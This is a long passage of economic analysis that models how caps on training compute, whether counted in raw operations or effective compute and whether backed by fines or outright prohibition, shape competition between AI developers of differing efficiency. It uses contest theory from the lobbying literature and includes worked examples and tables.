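In a lottery contest without a cap, the efficient developer would use 44.4 units of effective compute and its rival 22.2. A cap below 44.4 restricts the efficient developer first. With a cap of E = 36, the efficient developer trains at the cap and its rival increases its use from 22.2 to 24. The efficient developer's chance of winning falls from 67 to 60 per cent. The total cost also falls, from 44.4 to 42, because the efficient developer saves more than its rival adds in spending.

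Once the cap is at or below 25, both developers train up to it and have even odds of winning. With E = 15, the efficient developer pays 7.5 and its rival pays 15, so their payoffs are 42.5 and 35. Compared with having no cap, the less efficient developer's payoff more than triples, while the efficient developer's falls by only about 2.

| Contest | Effective cap | Efficient developer wins | Efficient developer's cost | Less efficient developer's cost | Total cost | Payoffs |
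|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction | None | 75% | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 and 0 |
| All-pay auction | 80 | 75% | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 and 0 |
| All-pay auction | 49 | 50% | 24.5 | 49 | 73.5 | 25.5 and 1 |
| All-pay auction | 40 | 50% | 20 | 40 | 60 | 30 and 10 |
| All-pay auction | 20 | 50% | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 and 30 |
| Lottery | None | 67% | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 44.4 and 11.1 |
| Lottery | 36 | 60% | 18 | 24 | 42 | 42 and 16 |
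| Lottery | 15 | 50% | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 42.5 and 35 |

A tighter cap always lowers total spending in the lottery. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that Che and Gale's perverse effect does not occur in lottery contests. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, similarly found that when a higher bid doesn't guarantee a win, a designer who wants to maximize total bids should set no cap. So a strict effective cap gives even odds under both rules, but it can raise spending only if a small lead guarantees a win.

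### Ties and the laboratory evidence

The even odds in the all-pay auction assume that a coin toss decides the winner when two developers have exactly the same effective compute. That is a natural assumption, but the efficient developer might instead win every tie, perhaps because it has more customers or a better-known product. With E = 40, it could then guarantee itself the prize by spending 20. In equilibrium, its rival would stay out 80 per cent of the time, and the efficient developer would win 96 per cent of races. Total spending would fall to 20. The same would happen if the regulator slightly underestimated the efficient developer's multiplier, because that developer could then use slightly more effective compute than its rival was allowed.

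Nora Szech studied such tie-breaking rules in 2015. According to *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022), she found that caps no longer raise spending if the stronger side wins all ties. If ties favour the weaker side, a looser cap can raise spending further than Che and Gale's cap does. In the running example, spending is highest with a cap of 66.7 and a rule that lets the less efficient developer win two-thirds of ties. Both developers then train at the cap, make no profit and together spend the full 100.

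Llorente-Saguer and colleagues also tested the theory on 240 participants, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Bonn. They paired a player who valued the prize at 180 with one who valued it at 60, and compared a cap of 29 with one too high to matter.

| | Predicted, no effective limit | Observed, no effective limit | Predicted, cap of 29 | Observed, cap of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger player's average bid | 30 | 33.3 | 29 | 25.2 |
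| Weaker player's average bid | 10 | 12.4 | 29 | 20.2 |
| Total | 40 | 45.7 | 58 | 45.4 |

The cap encouraged the weaker players but made the stronger ones bid less, and total spending didn't change. The average payoffs imply that the stronger player's share of wins fell from 78 to 65 per cent, while the theory predicts a fall from 83 to 50. The weaker players still gave up 22 per cent of the time, bidding exactly zero. AI companies have more at stake than students and more time to think, so they may come closer to the equilibrium. Still, the experiment supports the levelling effect much better than the rise in spending.

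### More than two developers

A strict cap can also draw in developers that would otherwise stay out. Without a cap, a third developer with a multiplier of 0.9 would stay out of the all-pay auction, because only the two strongest bidders are active in Che and Gale's model. With E = 25, the third developer can reach the cap for 27.8, and a three-way tie gives each developer a third of the prize, worth 33.3. There is then an equilibrium in which all three train at the cap, at a total cost of 65.3. With only the first two developers, the same cap would bring the total down to 37.5.

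The result is different when there are many contestants and many prizes, as there might be if AI companies competed for many separate markets. Olszewski and Siegel (2016) showed in *Bid Caps in Contests* that a rigid cap always lowers total bids in such a contest, provided that each further unit of effort costs no more than the last. They explain that Che and Gale's abrupt jump occurs because the weaker of two contestants faces a strong rival while the stronger faces a weak one, so a small change in the cap can bring the weaker one in all at once. In a large contest, everyone faces nearly the same competition, so a small change in the cap has only a small effect.

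This can reverse if chips and electricity become more expensive as a developer buys more. A cap then saves the largest developers a lot of money for a small reduction in compute, while smaller developers can expand cheaply. Olszewski and Siegel give examples in which total bids rise under a cap and every contestant is at least as well off.

### Fines instead of a prohibition

The analysis so far assumes that nobody can exceed the cap. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, point out that real limits are often softer. American baseball and basketball teams, for instance, may exceed their salary caps if they pay a "luxury tax". Kaplan and Wettstein found that a cap that contestants can exceed by paying a penalty lowers bids but changes neither the odds nor expected total spending, including penalties.

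The argument is easiest to follow if we imagine contestants choosing how much to pay rather than how much to bid. If both face the same schedule of costs and penalties, whoever pays more also bids more. The penalty changes how large a bid each payment buys, but not who wins for a given pair of payments, so it gives neither contestant a reason to change how much they pay.

Che and Gale replied the same year that this depends on the penalty affecting both contestants in proportion to their existing costs. They define an "equalizing shift" as a change that narrows the stronger contestant's cost advantage. For each amount the weaker contestant might pay, their test compares the stronger contestant's cost of matching the bid that amount buys before the change with its cost of matching the bid that amount buys afterward. The shift is equalizing if this cost never falls, and strictly equalizing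 if it also rises when the weaker contestant pays its maximum. A strictly equalizing shift always raises expected total cost.

Whether a fine has this effect on AI developers depends on how the regulator calculates it. Suppose the cap is 40 effective units and the fine is 1 for every raw operation a developer uses beyond it. The less efficient developer can afford at most 70 effective units, paying 70 for operations and 30 in fines. The efficient developer needs only 35 operations to match that, 15 of them over the limit, so it pays a total of 50. Without the fine, the less efficient developer could afford 100 effective units, and matching that also cost the efficient developer 50. The fine therefore leaves the efficient developer's advantage unchanged, and it still wins three races in four.

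Now suppose the fine is 1 for every excess effective unit. The less efficient developer's maximum is still 70, but the efficient developer has to pay 65 to match it, 35 for operations and 30 in fines. Its profit falls from 50 to 35, and it wins only 64.5 per cent of the time.

| Rule above 40 effective units | Efficient developer wins | Total cost, including fines | Total effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
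| No restriction | 75% | 50 | 75 |
| Fine of 1 per excess operation | 75% | 50 | 61.5 |
| Fine of 1 per excess effective unit | 64.5% | 65 | 69.8 |
| Extremely high fine per excess effective unit | 54% | 80 | 60 |
| Absolute prohibition | 50% | 60 | 80 |

Che and Gale describe the contrast as one between fines, which have no effect on total cost, and non-monetary penalties such as prison, which raise it. In their model, the stronger lobbyist is better at raising money, and that makes fines easier to pay as well. Better algorithms don't help a company pay a fine. A fine on excess effective compute therefore works like their non-monetary penalty, even though the company pays it in money. (Their reply also considers caps that push contestants towards kinds of effort the cap doesn't cover.)

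The last two rows of the table show that an extremely high fine and a prohibition have quite different effects. Developers tied at the cap can't break the tie under a prohibition, but with a fine, either one can get ahead by exceeding the cap very slightly and paying a substantial penalty. This makes the race more expensive, and the less efficient developer stays out a fifth of the time. Total effective compute is lower as a result.

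A fine is also not neutral when one side is preferred. Pastine and Pastine (2009), in *Caps on Political Contributions, Monetary Penalties and Politician Preferences*, studied a politician who favours one lobbyist, so that the other has to outbid it by some margin. The lobbyist who needs the larger bid reaches the cap first. A government that prefers one of two AI suppliers, or customers reluctant to switch, could have the same effect, and the fine would then hurt whichever developer had to overcome that preference.

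### Choosing a cap before knowing the contestants

In the running example, the caps that raise spending lie in a fairly narrow range, and a regulator would have to know the developers' values and multipliers to find it. A law usually stays in force after such knowledge is out of date. Matejka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, therefore studied the average effect of a cap that the government sets before it knows how much each lobbyist values the prize.

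In their version of Che and Gale's contest, the government knows only that the two lobbyists' values are drawn independently from a uniform distribution. The lobbyists learn both values before they bid. A lower cap raises spending for some pairs of values but lowers average spending across all pairs.

To apply this to developers, suppose each one's multiplier could be anything between 0 and 2. A cap of 40 then reduces average total effective compute from 55.6 to 45.9 and average total cost from 50 to 44.7. The same cap raises both totals when the multipliers are exactly 2 and 1. The regulator should therefore expect the cap to reduce both, although it may raise them for a particular pair of developers.

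Matejka and colleagues found that a lower cap also reduces expected spending if each lobbyist knows only its own value. Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002), in *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, likewise found that with such private information and linear costs, a cap can't raise the average bid, however many bidders there are.

These results are reassuring about caps in general, but less so when the leading developers are already known, because the averages assume that the contestants are interchangeable beforehand. A regulator who knows that one developer is about twice as efficient as the other is closer to Che and Gale's case, and would do well to avoid a cap just below half the weaker developer's value.

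### What levelling costs

Under a strict effective cap, the efficient developer wins half the time instead of three quarters. Che and Gale count this as a loss to society because the prize goes more often to the lobbyist who values it less. That reasoning doesn't carry over directly, because the prize is worth 100 to both developers, and the efficient one's value of 200 effective units reflects only its lower costs. Any loss comes from the extra operations that the less efficient developer needs. With E = 40, the developers' combined payoff falls from 50 to 40. With E = 20, it rises to 70 because they spend less in total.

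Who wins may matter for other reasons. Levelling the odds does harm if the efficient developer would also build safer or more useful products, but helps if that developer is the more reckless of the two. Che and Gale similarly argue that a cap on lobbying may benefit society by helping a poorly organised group, such as consumers, against a company.

The efficient developer has good reason to oppose a strict effective cap. In the all-pay auction, its payoff is 50 − E/2 for any cap below 50, which is always less than it would get without a cap. In the lottery, it gains only if the cap is below 11.1, where the savings from spending less on computation outweigh its lost advantage. Its rival gains from any cap that binds in the lottery and any cap below 50 in the auction, though sometimes very little. For example, a cap of 49 in the auction lowers the efficient developer's payoff by 24.5 and raises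 its rival's by 1, and the other 23.5 is spent on extra computation.

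## A cap on raw operations and how it favours the more efficient developer

A nominal cap of 40 allows the more efficient developer in the running example to train a better model than its rival can. Each may use 40 units of operations, which amount to 40 units of effective compute for the less efficient developer and 80 for the more efficient one. The more efficient developer needs only a little over 20 units of operations to beat any model its rival may legally train. Under an effective cap of 40, neither developer could train a better model than the other.

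### The all-pay auction under a nominal cap

Under a strict effective cap, the less efficient developer has a good reason to train at the limit, because it would at least tie. A nominal cap removes that assurance, because the more efficient developer can always reach slightly higher effective compute.

It won't give up altogether, though, for the same reason as in the race without a cap, and the equilibrium is again in mixed strategies:

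- The efficient developer uses 40 units of effective compute (20 units of operations) 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise it picks its effective compute at random between 0 and 40.
- The less efficient developer stays out 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise it picks at random between 0 and 40.

These numbers follow from requiring that neither developer can gain by favouring one size of run over another. A run of e effective units costs the less efficient developer e, so it breaks even only if it wins with probability e/100. The efficient developer must therefore use fewer than e units in e per cent of races. Runs below 40 units thus make up 40 per cent of its total, and the other 60 per cent must be at exactly 40, because a larger run would be a waste.

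The efficient developer can spend 20, win for certain and get a payoff of 80. A smaller run of e units costs it e/2, and gives the same expected payoff only if it wins with probability (80 + e/2)/100. This probability approaches 80 per cent as e approaches zero, so the less efficient developer has to stay out 80 per cent of the time.

Under the cap, the less efficient developer enters one race in five and wins a fifth of those. The efficient developer therefore wins 96 per cent of the time, up from 75 per cent without a cap. On average it spends 16 and its rival spends 4, so total spending falls from 50 to 20. The efficient developer's payoff rises from 50 to 80, while its rival's stays at 0.

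To be sure of winning, the efficient developer wants slightly more than 40 effective units, but there is no smallest number above 40. These strategies follow the usual convention that it can use exactly 40 and win any tie there. The outcome is therefore the same as under an effective cap of 40 with every tie going to the efficient developer. Pastine and Pastine (2023), in *Equilibrium existence and expected payoffs in all-pay auctions with constraints*, get the same effect by requiring contestants to stay strictly below their limits. They point out that the distinction is arbitrary for money, since a limit of $10,000 is the same as a rule that spending must be less than $10,000.01.

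For a prize worth v, an efficiency ratio k above 1 and a nominal cap X below v, with the less efficient developer's multiplier set to 1, the same reasoning gives:

- Efficient developer's strategy: exactly X effective units with probability 1 − X/v, and otherwise a random amount between 0 and X
- Less efficient developer's strategy: no run with probability 1 − X/(kv), and otherwise a random amount between 0 and X
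- Efficient developer's chance of winning: 1 − (X/v)²/(2k)
- Total spending: X/k
- Payoffs: v − X/k for the efficient developer and 0 for its rival

These formulas are a limiting case of a published result about elections. Pastine and Pastine (2012), in *Incumbency advantage and political campaign spending limits*, model two candidates who face the same spending limit but differ in initial popularity, in how easily they raise money and in how well they turn money into votes. As the difference in initial popularity approaches zero, and if both candidates raise money equally easily, their model gives exactly the odds and payoffs above, with operations in place of money. Applying it to AI developers is an inference from the theory.

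Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, describes how a cap changes behaviour when the stronger bidder wins ties. Neither bidder changes its bids below the cap. The stronger bidder lowers every bid above the cap to the cap, and the weaker bidder lowers every such bid to zero. In the running example without a cap, the less efficient developer uses more than 40 units in 30 per cent of races. With the cap, it abandons those runs, so the share of races it stays out of rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

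### Comparison with an effective cap

| All-pay auction, k = 2 | No cap | Nominal cap of 40 | Effective cap of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient developer wins | 75% | 96% | 50% |
| Efficient developer's payoff | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Less efficient developer's payoff | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total spending | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| Total effective compute | 75 | 36 | 80 |
| Average effective compute of the best model | 58.3 | 32.5 | 40 |

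The nominal cap reduces spending by making the race so one-sided that the weaker developer rarely competes. Total spending under a nominal cap is X/k, so it falls steadily as the cap tightens, without the jump that occurs at an effective cap of 50.

These numbers might appeal to someone who wants to hold back the most capable models. An effective cap of 32.5 would keep the best model at the same average level, but the developers would spend 48.8 in total instead of 20, and the odds would be even.

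But the low figure for the best model depends on there being only one leader. Suppose a second developer also has a multiplier of 2. Under a nominal cap of 40, the two efficient developers both train at the limit, because an even chance of winning is worth 50 and costs 40. Each then has 80 units of effective compute, twice what an effective cap of 40 would allow, and the less efficient developer has no chance. A nominal cap of X allows a developer with multiplier k to use up to kX of effective compute, and a lone leader uses less only because it has no equal competitor.

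The model also implies that an inspector would seldom find anyone training at the limit. With a cap of 40 and a single leader, the efficient developer never uses more than 20 units of operations, and its rival's runs are rare and spread evenly up to 40. The cap cuts total spending by more than half, but an inspector could easily conclude that it had no effect.

In Pastine and Pastine's model of elections, a spending limit changes how both candidates behave without making either likely to spend exactly the maximum. They therefore warn against inferring that a limit hardly matters because most candidates spend less than it allows. Some observers drew that inference from the Canadian federal elections of 1997 and 2000, in which 89 per cent of candidates spent less than 90 per cent of their limit.

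### Reach and the efficient developer's unused allowance

Reach offers a quicker way to find the payoffs. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) ranks contestants by their reach. When there is one prize, the second-highest reach sets the threshold. A contestant's expected payoff is what it would gain by winning with a score equal to the threshold, or zero if that would be a loss. In the running example, the score is effective compute. This method works even when the equilibrium strategies are hard to calculate.

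Pastine and Pastine extend Siegel's method for contests without caps to contests with them. Under a nominal cap of 40, the less efficient developer's reach is 40 and the efficient developer's is 80, so the threshold is 40. Matching that threshold costs the efficient developer 20, which leaves a payoff of 80. The less efficient developer would gain 60 if it could win with 40 units, but competition from its rival reduces its average payoff to zero.

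*All-Pay Contests with Constraints* (Pastine and Pastine, 2011 draft) shows that when there is one prize, small changes in a contestant's limit affect payoffs only if that contestant has the second-highest reach. In the running example, the nominal cap therefore restrains only the less efficient developer. A regulator could exempt the efficient developer entirely, and neither developer would change its behaviour.

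In effective units, a nominal cap limits the less efficient developer to 40 and the more efficient one to 80. Hart (2016), in *Allocation Games with Caps*, solved all-pay auctions with unequal caps like these. Cohen, Levi and Sela (2017), in *All-Pay Auctions with Asymmetric Effort Constraints*, studied a version in which contestants can only bid whole multiples of some smallest unit. With two contestants, as that unit shrinks, only the one with the higher cap has a positive payoff, however much each values the prize. Its payoff is its own value minus its rival's cap. For the efficient developer this is 200 − 40, or 160 effective units, which is 80 raw units at its efficiency.

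Cohen and colleagues also consider a limit on the stronger contestant alone. Suppose a regulator limits the efficient developer to just under 50 units of operations, or 100 effective units, and leaves its rival free. This barely restricts the efficient developer, which would never use more than 50 units without the limit. But the less efficient developer can now guarantee a win by using 100 units, and in equilibrium it does so half the time. It wins three races in four, and total spending doubles to 100. The odds therefore depend heavily on which developer has the higher ceiling in effective units, even when the ceilings are almost the same.

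The method also suggests that an effective cap of 25 could draw in a weaker third developer, with a multiplier of 0.9, because all three could tie. Under a nominal cap of 25, that developer would have a lower ceiling than the other two and lose money on a run of any size, so it would stay out. Cohen and colleagues find more generally that if one contestant has a higher cap than all the others, none of the others can expect a profit, however many there are.

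### How small an advantage is enough

The efficiency ratio matters surprisingly little to the odds under a strict nominal cap, as long as it is above 1.

| Efficiency ratio k | Efficient developer wins, no cap | Efficient developer wins, nominal cap of 40 | Total spending under the cap | Efficient developer's payoff under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 80 | 10 |
| 1.01 | 50.5% | 92.1% | 39.6 | 60.4 |
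| 1.1 | 54.5% | 92.7% | 36.4 | 63.6 |
| 1.5 | 66.7% | 94.7% | 26.7 | 73.3 |
| 2 | 75% | 96% | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 98% | 10 | 90 |

If the developers are equally efficient, both train at the cap and have even odds. A 1 per cent efficiency advantage raises the more efficient developer's chance of winning to 92 per cent and halves total spending. Without a cap, the same advantage hardly matters. The less efficient developer can make up for it by using 1 per cent more operations, but the cap prevents this.

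Pastine and Pastine explain why exact equality is a special case. Laws usually limit what people do, such as how much they donate, rather than how much influence their actions have. Two people under the same legal limit therefore have different limits on influence if one is even slightly better at turning donations into favours. Che and Gale's lobbyists tie at the cap only because each dollar buys both exactly the same influence. AI developers are very unlikely to have identical multipliers.

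The 92 per cent figure, however, depends heavily on the assumptions. It assumes that the less efficient developer knows it is behind, but a 1 per cent difference would be almost impossible to detect from outside. A developer that thought it might be ahead would presumably withdraw less often. The figure also assumes that a model trained with 1 per cent more effective compute wins every time, which is hard to believe of real training runs.

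### Nominal caps when training involves luck

In the lottery contest, a nominal cap preserves the efficient developer's advantage without increasing it. Both developers use 22.2 units of operations when there is no cap, so a cap above that level changes nothing. Under a lower cap, both train at the cap, and the efficient developer still has twice its rival's effective compute and wins two races in three.

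With X = 15, the efficient developer's payoff is 66.7 − 15, or 51.7, and its rival's is 33.3 − 15, or 18.3. Each gets 7.2 more than it would without a cap, because each spends less and their relative positions don't change. An effective-compute cap of 15 would instead give the efficient developer 42.5 and its rival 35.

The efficient developer gains from a binding nominal cap in both contests, while its rival gains in the lottery and loses nothing in the auction. A strict effective cap nearly always leaves the efficient developer worse off. If companies have much influence over the form of a cap, we should therefore expect those with the best algorithms to argue for counting raw operations.

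Mealem and Nitzan's formula covers the races between the two contests. If both developers train at the same nominal cap, the odds favour the more efficient one by k^r to 1, where r is the exponent on effort. When k = 2, these odds are 2 to 1 in the lottery, 4 to 1 if the exponent is 2, and 16 to 1 if it is 4. The less efficient developer finds training worthwhile at those odds only if the cap is below 20 when the exponent is 2, or below 5.9 when it is 4. Under a looser cap, it would sometimes stay out.

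Which of these AI most resembles depends on how much luck affects the result of a training run compared with the gap between developers. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold efficiency gap between a developer's models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose that this gap is entirely due to luck, that luck follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that two developers train at the cap, one twice as efficient as the other. The more efficient developer would then have the better model 63 per cent of the time, slightly less often than in the lottery.

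That surely overstates the role of luck. If luck accounted for only a fourfold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, the efficient developer would come out ahead 82 per cent of the time, and if the gap were twofold, 96 or 97 per cent.

For an efficiency ratio of about 2, then, the lottery is the better model unless developers can predict the results of their training runs fairly precisely. The auction is more realistic when k is large. It also fits better if most customers choose whichever model is slightly ahead, but only after chance has determined which model that is. A nominal cap will probably preserve or somewhat increase a modest algorithmic advantage, but it probably won't make a developer with a 1 per cent edge almost certain to win.

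### A richer developer against a more efficient one

So far, both developers have valued the prize at 100. Now suppose a rich developer with a multiplier of 1 values it at 300, perhaps because it has cheaper capital or a larger business that would benefit. Its poorer rival has a multiplier of 2 and still values it at 100.

In an all-pay auction without a cap, the rich developer has the greater reach. It would use up to 300 effective units, while the poorer developer would spend its full 100 to get 200. The rich developer therefore wins two-thirds of the races and has a payoff of 100. It never needs more than 200 units of operations, so a nominal cap above 200 has no effect.

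Any cap below 200 reverses their positions. With X = 190, for example, the rich developer can reach only 190 effective units, while the poorer developer can still reach 200 using 100 units of operations.

| Nominal cap | Poorer, more efficient developer wins | Its payoff | Rich developer's payoff | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0 | 100 | 133.3 |
| Just below 200 | 67% | 0 | 0 | 166.7 |
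| 150 | 81% | 25 | 0 | 112.5 |
| 100 | 92% | 50 | 0 | 66.7 |
| 40 | 99% | 80 | 0 | 22.7 |

As soon as the cap binds, the poorer developer's chance of winning doubles and the rich developer loses its entire profit. Total spending also jumps, because the poorer developer now has a chance of outbidding its rival and starts to make large runs that it would otherwise have avoided. A nominal cap can therefore raise the cost of a race when the richer developer is the less efficient one. In this example, it does so at any level between about 170 and 200.

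The election model of Pastine and Pastine explains the reversal. Without a spending limit, an advantage in raising money and an advantage in using it have much the same effect, because both make votes cheaper. Once a limit binds, a candidate who raises money more easily can no longer use that advantage to spend more, but one who spends it more effectively still gains extra votes. Similarly, a richer developer can't buy more operations than the cap allows, but one with better algorithms still gets more out of each operation.

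The lottery produces the same reversal, but more gradually, because a small lead isn't decisive. Without a cap, the rich developer uses 72 units of operations and the poorer one uses 24, which gives the rich developer a 60 per cent chance of winning. With a cap of 50, their odds are even. At or below 22.2, both train at the limit and the poorer developer wins two races in three.

American labs have much more compute than Chinese labs, but Chinese labs may have more efficient methods. If they do, a nominal cap strict enough to bind both sides would favour Chinese developers. If American methods are more efficient, the same cap would protect an American lead even after China had caught up in chips. Estimates of relative efficiency are too uncertain to say which is true, especially at the amount of compute the cap would allow. A government that agreed to equal limits on FLOP would therefore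 be relying, perhaps unknowingly, on the efficiency of its own developers' algorithms.

### Head starts

A less efficient developer may have other advantages, such as loyal customers or a good model trained before the cap took effect. Pastine and Pastine study the equivalent situation in elections, where an incumbent begins with more support and a challenger may get more votes from each dollar.

Suppose the less efficient developer has a head start equivalent to 10 effective units, and both developers again value the prize at 100. Under a nominal cap of 40, the less efficient developer can reach a total of 50, but the efficient developer can still reach 80. The efficient developer still wins 96 per cent of the time, but its payoff falls from 80 to 75 because it has to overcome the head start.

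A much stricter cap reverses the result. With X = 11, the efficient developer can reach 22 and its rival 21, and in the all-pay auction the efficient developer wins 99.7 per cent of the time. With X = 9, it can reach only 18 while its rival can reach 19, and its chance of winning falls to 0.6 per cent. With a cap below 5, the efficient developer can't match its rival's head start, so neither developer trains and the less efficient one wins by default.

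The more efficient developer has the advantage if X × (k − 1), the extra effective compute it gets from better methods at the cap, exceeds its rival's head start. Under a cap of 40, a 1 per cent efficiency advantage adds only 0.4 effective units, which a rival's slightly better reputation could easily outweigh. When developers are nearly equal, the outcome under a strict nominal cap therefore depends on the small differences that remain, and efficiency may not be the most important of them.

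For elections, Pastine and Pastine conclude that a limit helps the challenger only if the challenger spends money more effectively, the incumbent's head start is mild, and the limit is moderate. Otherwise it helps the incumbent, no matter how much more easily the incumbent can raise money.

In *Politician preferences, law-abiding lobbyists and caps on political contributions*, Pastine and Pastine (2009) had found a similar pattern in lobbying. They consider a politician who favours one lobbyist, this time with a cap that nobody can exceed. A binding cap restrains only the other lobbyist, and tightening it always helps the favourite. If the favourite is also the lobbyist who values the prize less, the advantage can pass to the favourite as soon as the cap binds, and total contributions then jump. Pastine and Pastine expect much the same if the politician's preference multiplies the favourite's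 contributions instead of adding a fixed amount to them, which is closer to how an efficiency multiplier works.

The evidence from real elections is mixed. Pastine and Pastine discuss a study of Canadian federal elections by Milligan and Rekkas, which found that lower spending limits made races closer. Pastine and Pastine's model predicts the opposite for a popular incumbent. They suggest that incumbents in parliamentary systems with strong parties are less well known than American senators, and so have a smaller head start. That is plausible, but the theory is hard to test because a limit can help either side depending on a quantity that nobody measures directly. The prediction that stricter limits reduce spending has somewhat better support. In the 1979 Canadian election, for instance, each extra dollar that the limit allowed in Ontario was associated with about 58 cents more spending by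 candidates.

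## How a compute cap shifts effort into algorithm research

A developer limited to 10 units of operations can still train a better model by improving its algorithms. The contests above rule this out, because they fix each developer's multiplier. Real companies spend heavily on raising theirs, and a nominal cap gives them more reason to, since better methods are the only way to increase effective compute once a developer has reached the cap. (An effective cap gives no such reason, because it limits the product a × x. Better methods then only make the permitted model cheaper.)

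Who benefits depends on whether the stronger developer's lead comes mostly from cheap chips or from better research.

### Capped money and uncapped effort

Che and Gale modeled this kind of substitution in their 2006 reply to Kaplan and Wettstein. A lobbyist's bid combines money with a second input, which they call effort. The government caps money but not effort. Each lobbyist picks the cheapest mix for a bid of a given size, but one who has reached the cap can raise the bid further only with effort.

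Che and Gale assume that the stronger lobbyist is relatively better at raising money, so it would put more money into any given bid than the weaker lobbyist would. If the cap lies between the amounts that the two would put into the largest bid the weaker lobbyist could profitably make, it raises the stronger lobbyist's costs and leaves the weaker one's unchanged. This is an equalizing shift, so expected total cost rises. Under a further assumption about how quickly the cost of extra effort rises, the weaker lobbyist also wins more often. Che and Gale expect much the same from a cap strict enough to restrict both, because it would still restrict the stronger lobbyist more.

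They don't consider the case where the stronger lobbyist relies less on money, but their argument also applies in reverse. A cap between the two lobbyists' spending levels would raise only the weaker one's costs, which would increase the stronger one's advantage. The weaker one would then compete less, and total cost would fall.

For AI developers, operations take the place of money and algorithm research takes the place of effort.

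### An example with two inputs

Suppose a developer pays p for each operation and can raise its multiplier to a at a cost of θ × a, where θ is the price of research. Training a model with 100 units of effective compute costs p × x + θ × a, where x is the number of operations and a × x = 100. Without a cap, the cheapest way to train it is to spend equal amounts on operations and research.

A strong developer faces a price of 1 for both research and operations. One possible rival pays four times as much for research, and another pays four times as much for operations.

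| Cost of 100 units of effective compute | Strong developer (p = 1, θ = 1) | Rival with costly research (p = 1, θ = 4) | Rival with costly operations (p = 4, θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20 (x = 10, a = 10) | 40 (x = 20, a = 5) | 40 (x = 5, a = 20) |
| X = 10 | 20 (x = 10, a = 10) | 50 (x = 10, a = 10) | 40 (x = 5, a = 20) |
| X = 5 | 25 (x = 5, a = 20) | 85 (x = 5, a = 20) | 40 (x = 5, a = 20) |

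Without a cap, the rival with costly research uses 20 operations to make up for its poor methods. A cap of 10 forces it to double its multiplier, which adds 20 to its research costs and saves only 10 in operations. The strong developer's cost doesn't change, because it would have used 10 operations anyway. With a cap of 5, both have to do more research, but the rival pays four times as much for it. The strong developer's cost advantage grows from a factor of 2 without a cap to 3.4, and it approaches 4 as the cap tightens.

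The rival's operations are expensive, so it already uses few enough that a cap of 5 doesn't affect it. The strong developer has to replace some of its cheap operations with research, and its advantage shrinks from a factor of 2 to 1.6. Under an extremely strict cap, the advantage would almost vanish, because operations would hardly matter and the two developers are equally good at research.

A cap on operations widens the relative cost gap between a strong developer and its rival if the strong developer leads by more in research than in the price of operations, and narrows it if the reverse is true. If the rival pays twice as much for both operations and research, its costs are double the strong developer's under any cap.

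### What the shift does to the race

Without a cap, either rival's costs are exactly twice the strong developer's at every level of effective compute, so the all-pay auction has the same odds and payoffs as in the running example. Che and Gale's formulas give the results under a cap when the prize is worth 100 to both sides:

| Strong developer's advantage | Cap on operations | Strong developer wins | Total cost | Part spent on research |
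|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | None | 75% | 50 | 25 |
| Cheaper research | 10 | 86% | 32.5 | 21.9 |
| Cheaper research | 5 | 87% | 28.8 | 23.0 |
| Cheaper operations | 10 | 59% | 70 | 42.7 |
| Cheaper operations | 5 | 52% | 85 | 65.7 |

Under a cap of 5, the rival with costly research can spend at most 100, with 5 going to operations and 95 to research. This gives it a multiplier of 23.75 and effective compute of about 119. The strong developer can match this for 28.75, so it expects a profit of 71.25. When the prizes are equal, the expected total cost of the race is also the cost of matching the rival's best possible model.

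Every cap raises research's share of spending, from half to more than three quarters when the cap is 5. But total research rises only when the cap makes the developers more evenly matched. When the strong developer is the better researcher, its rival gives up so often that the two together do slightly less research than they would without a cap.

*Multi-activity contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2010) proves a similar result for contests in which players can improve their chances in several ways. Restricting one activity increases total effort on the others if and only if the restriction makes the contest more balanced.

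The same pattern appears in a lottery contest. Suppose a developer's weight in the draw is the square root of its effective compute, so that doubling both operations and the multiplier doubles its weight. Without a cap, each developer spends 11.1 each on operations and research, and the strong developer wins two times in three. If the strong developer's advantage is in research, a cap of 5 changes neither the odds nor the spending on research. If its advantage is in operations, the same cap lowers its chance of winning to 56 per cent, and each developer's research spending rises to 12.3.

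In this model, the caps that do most to level the race also encourage the most algorithm research, so a regulator who wants to slow algorithmic progress faces a trade-off.

The example makes research look easier than it is by assuming that raising the multiplier from 19 to 20 costs no more than raising it from 1 to 2, whereas good ideas presumably get harder to find. It also assumes that a developer must pay for new research for each model, although one discovery can improve many models. Finally, it assumes that research needs no compute, or at least none that the cap limits.

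### How much compute new algorithms have needed

If inventing better algorithms takes little compute, even a cap that covers experiments would still allow most research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much compute past innovations took. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions of each model.

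For each one, he added up the operations needed to train every model in the original paper, including models trained only to test a single component. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods need many chips at once but only briefly.

Many of the totals are small. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, although Gundlach and colleagues attribute by far the largest single efficiency gain in their study to it. FlashAttention took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The experiments behind ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, needed a negligible number of operations but a lot of hardware.

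Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute limits. About half would have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half with only eight H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

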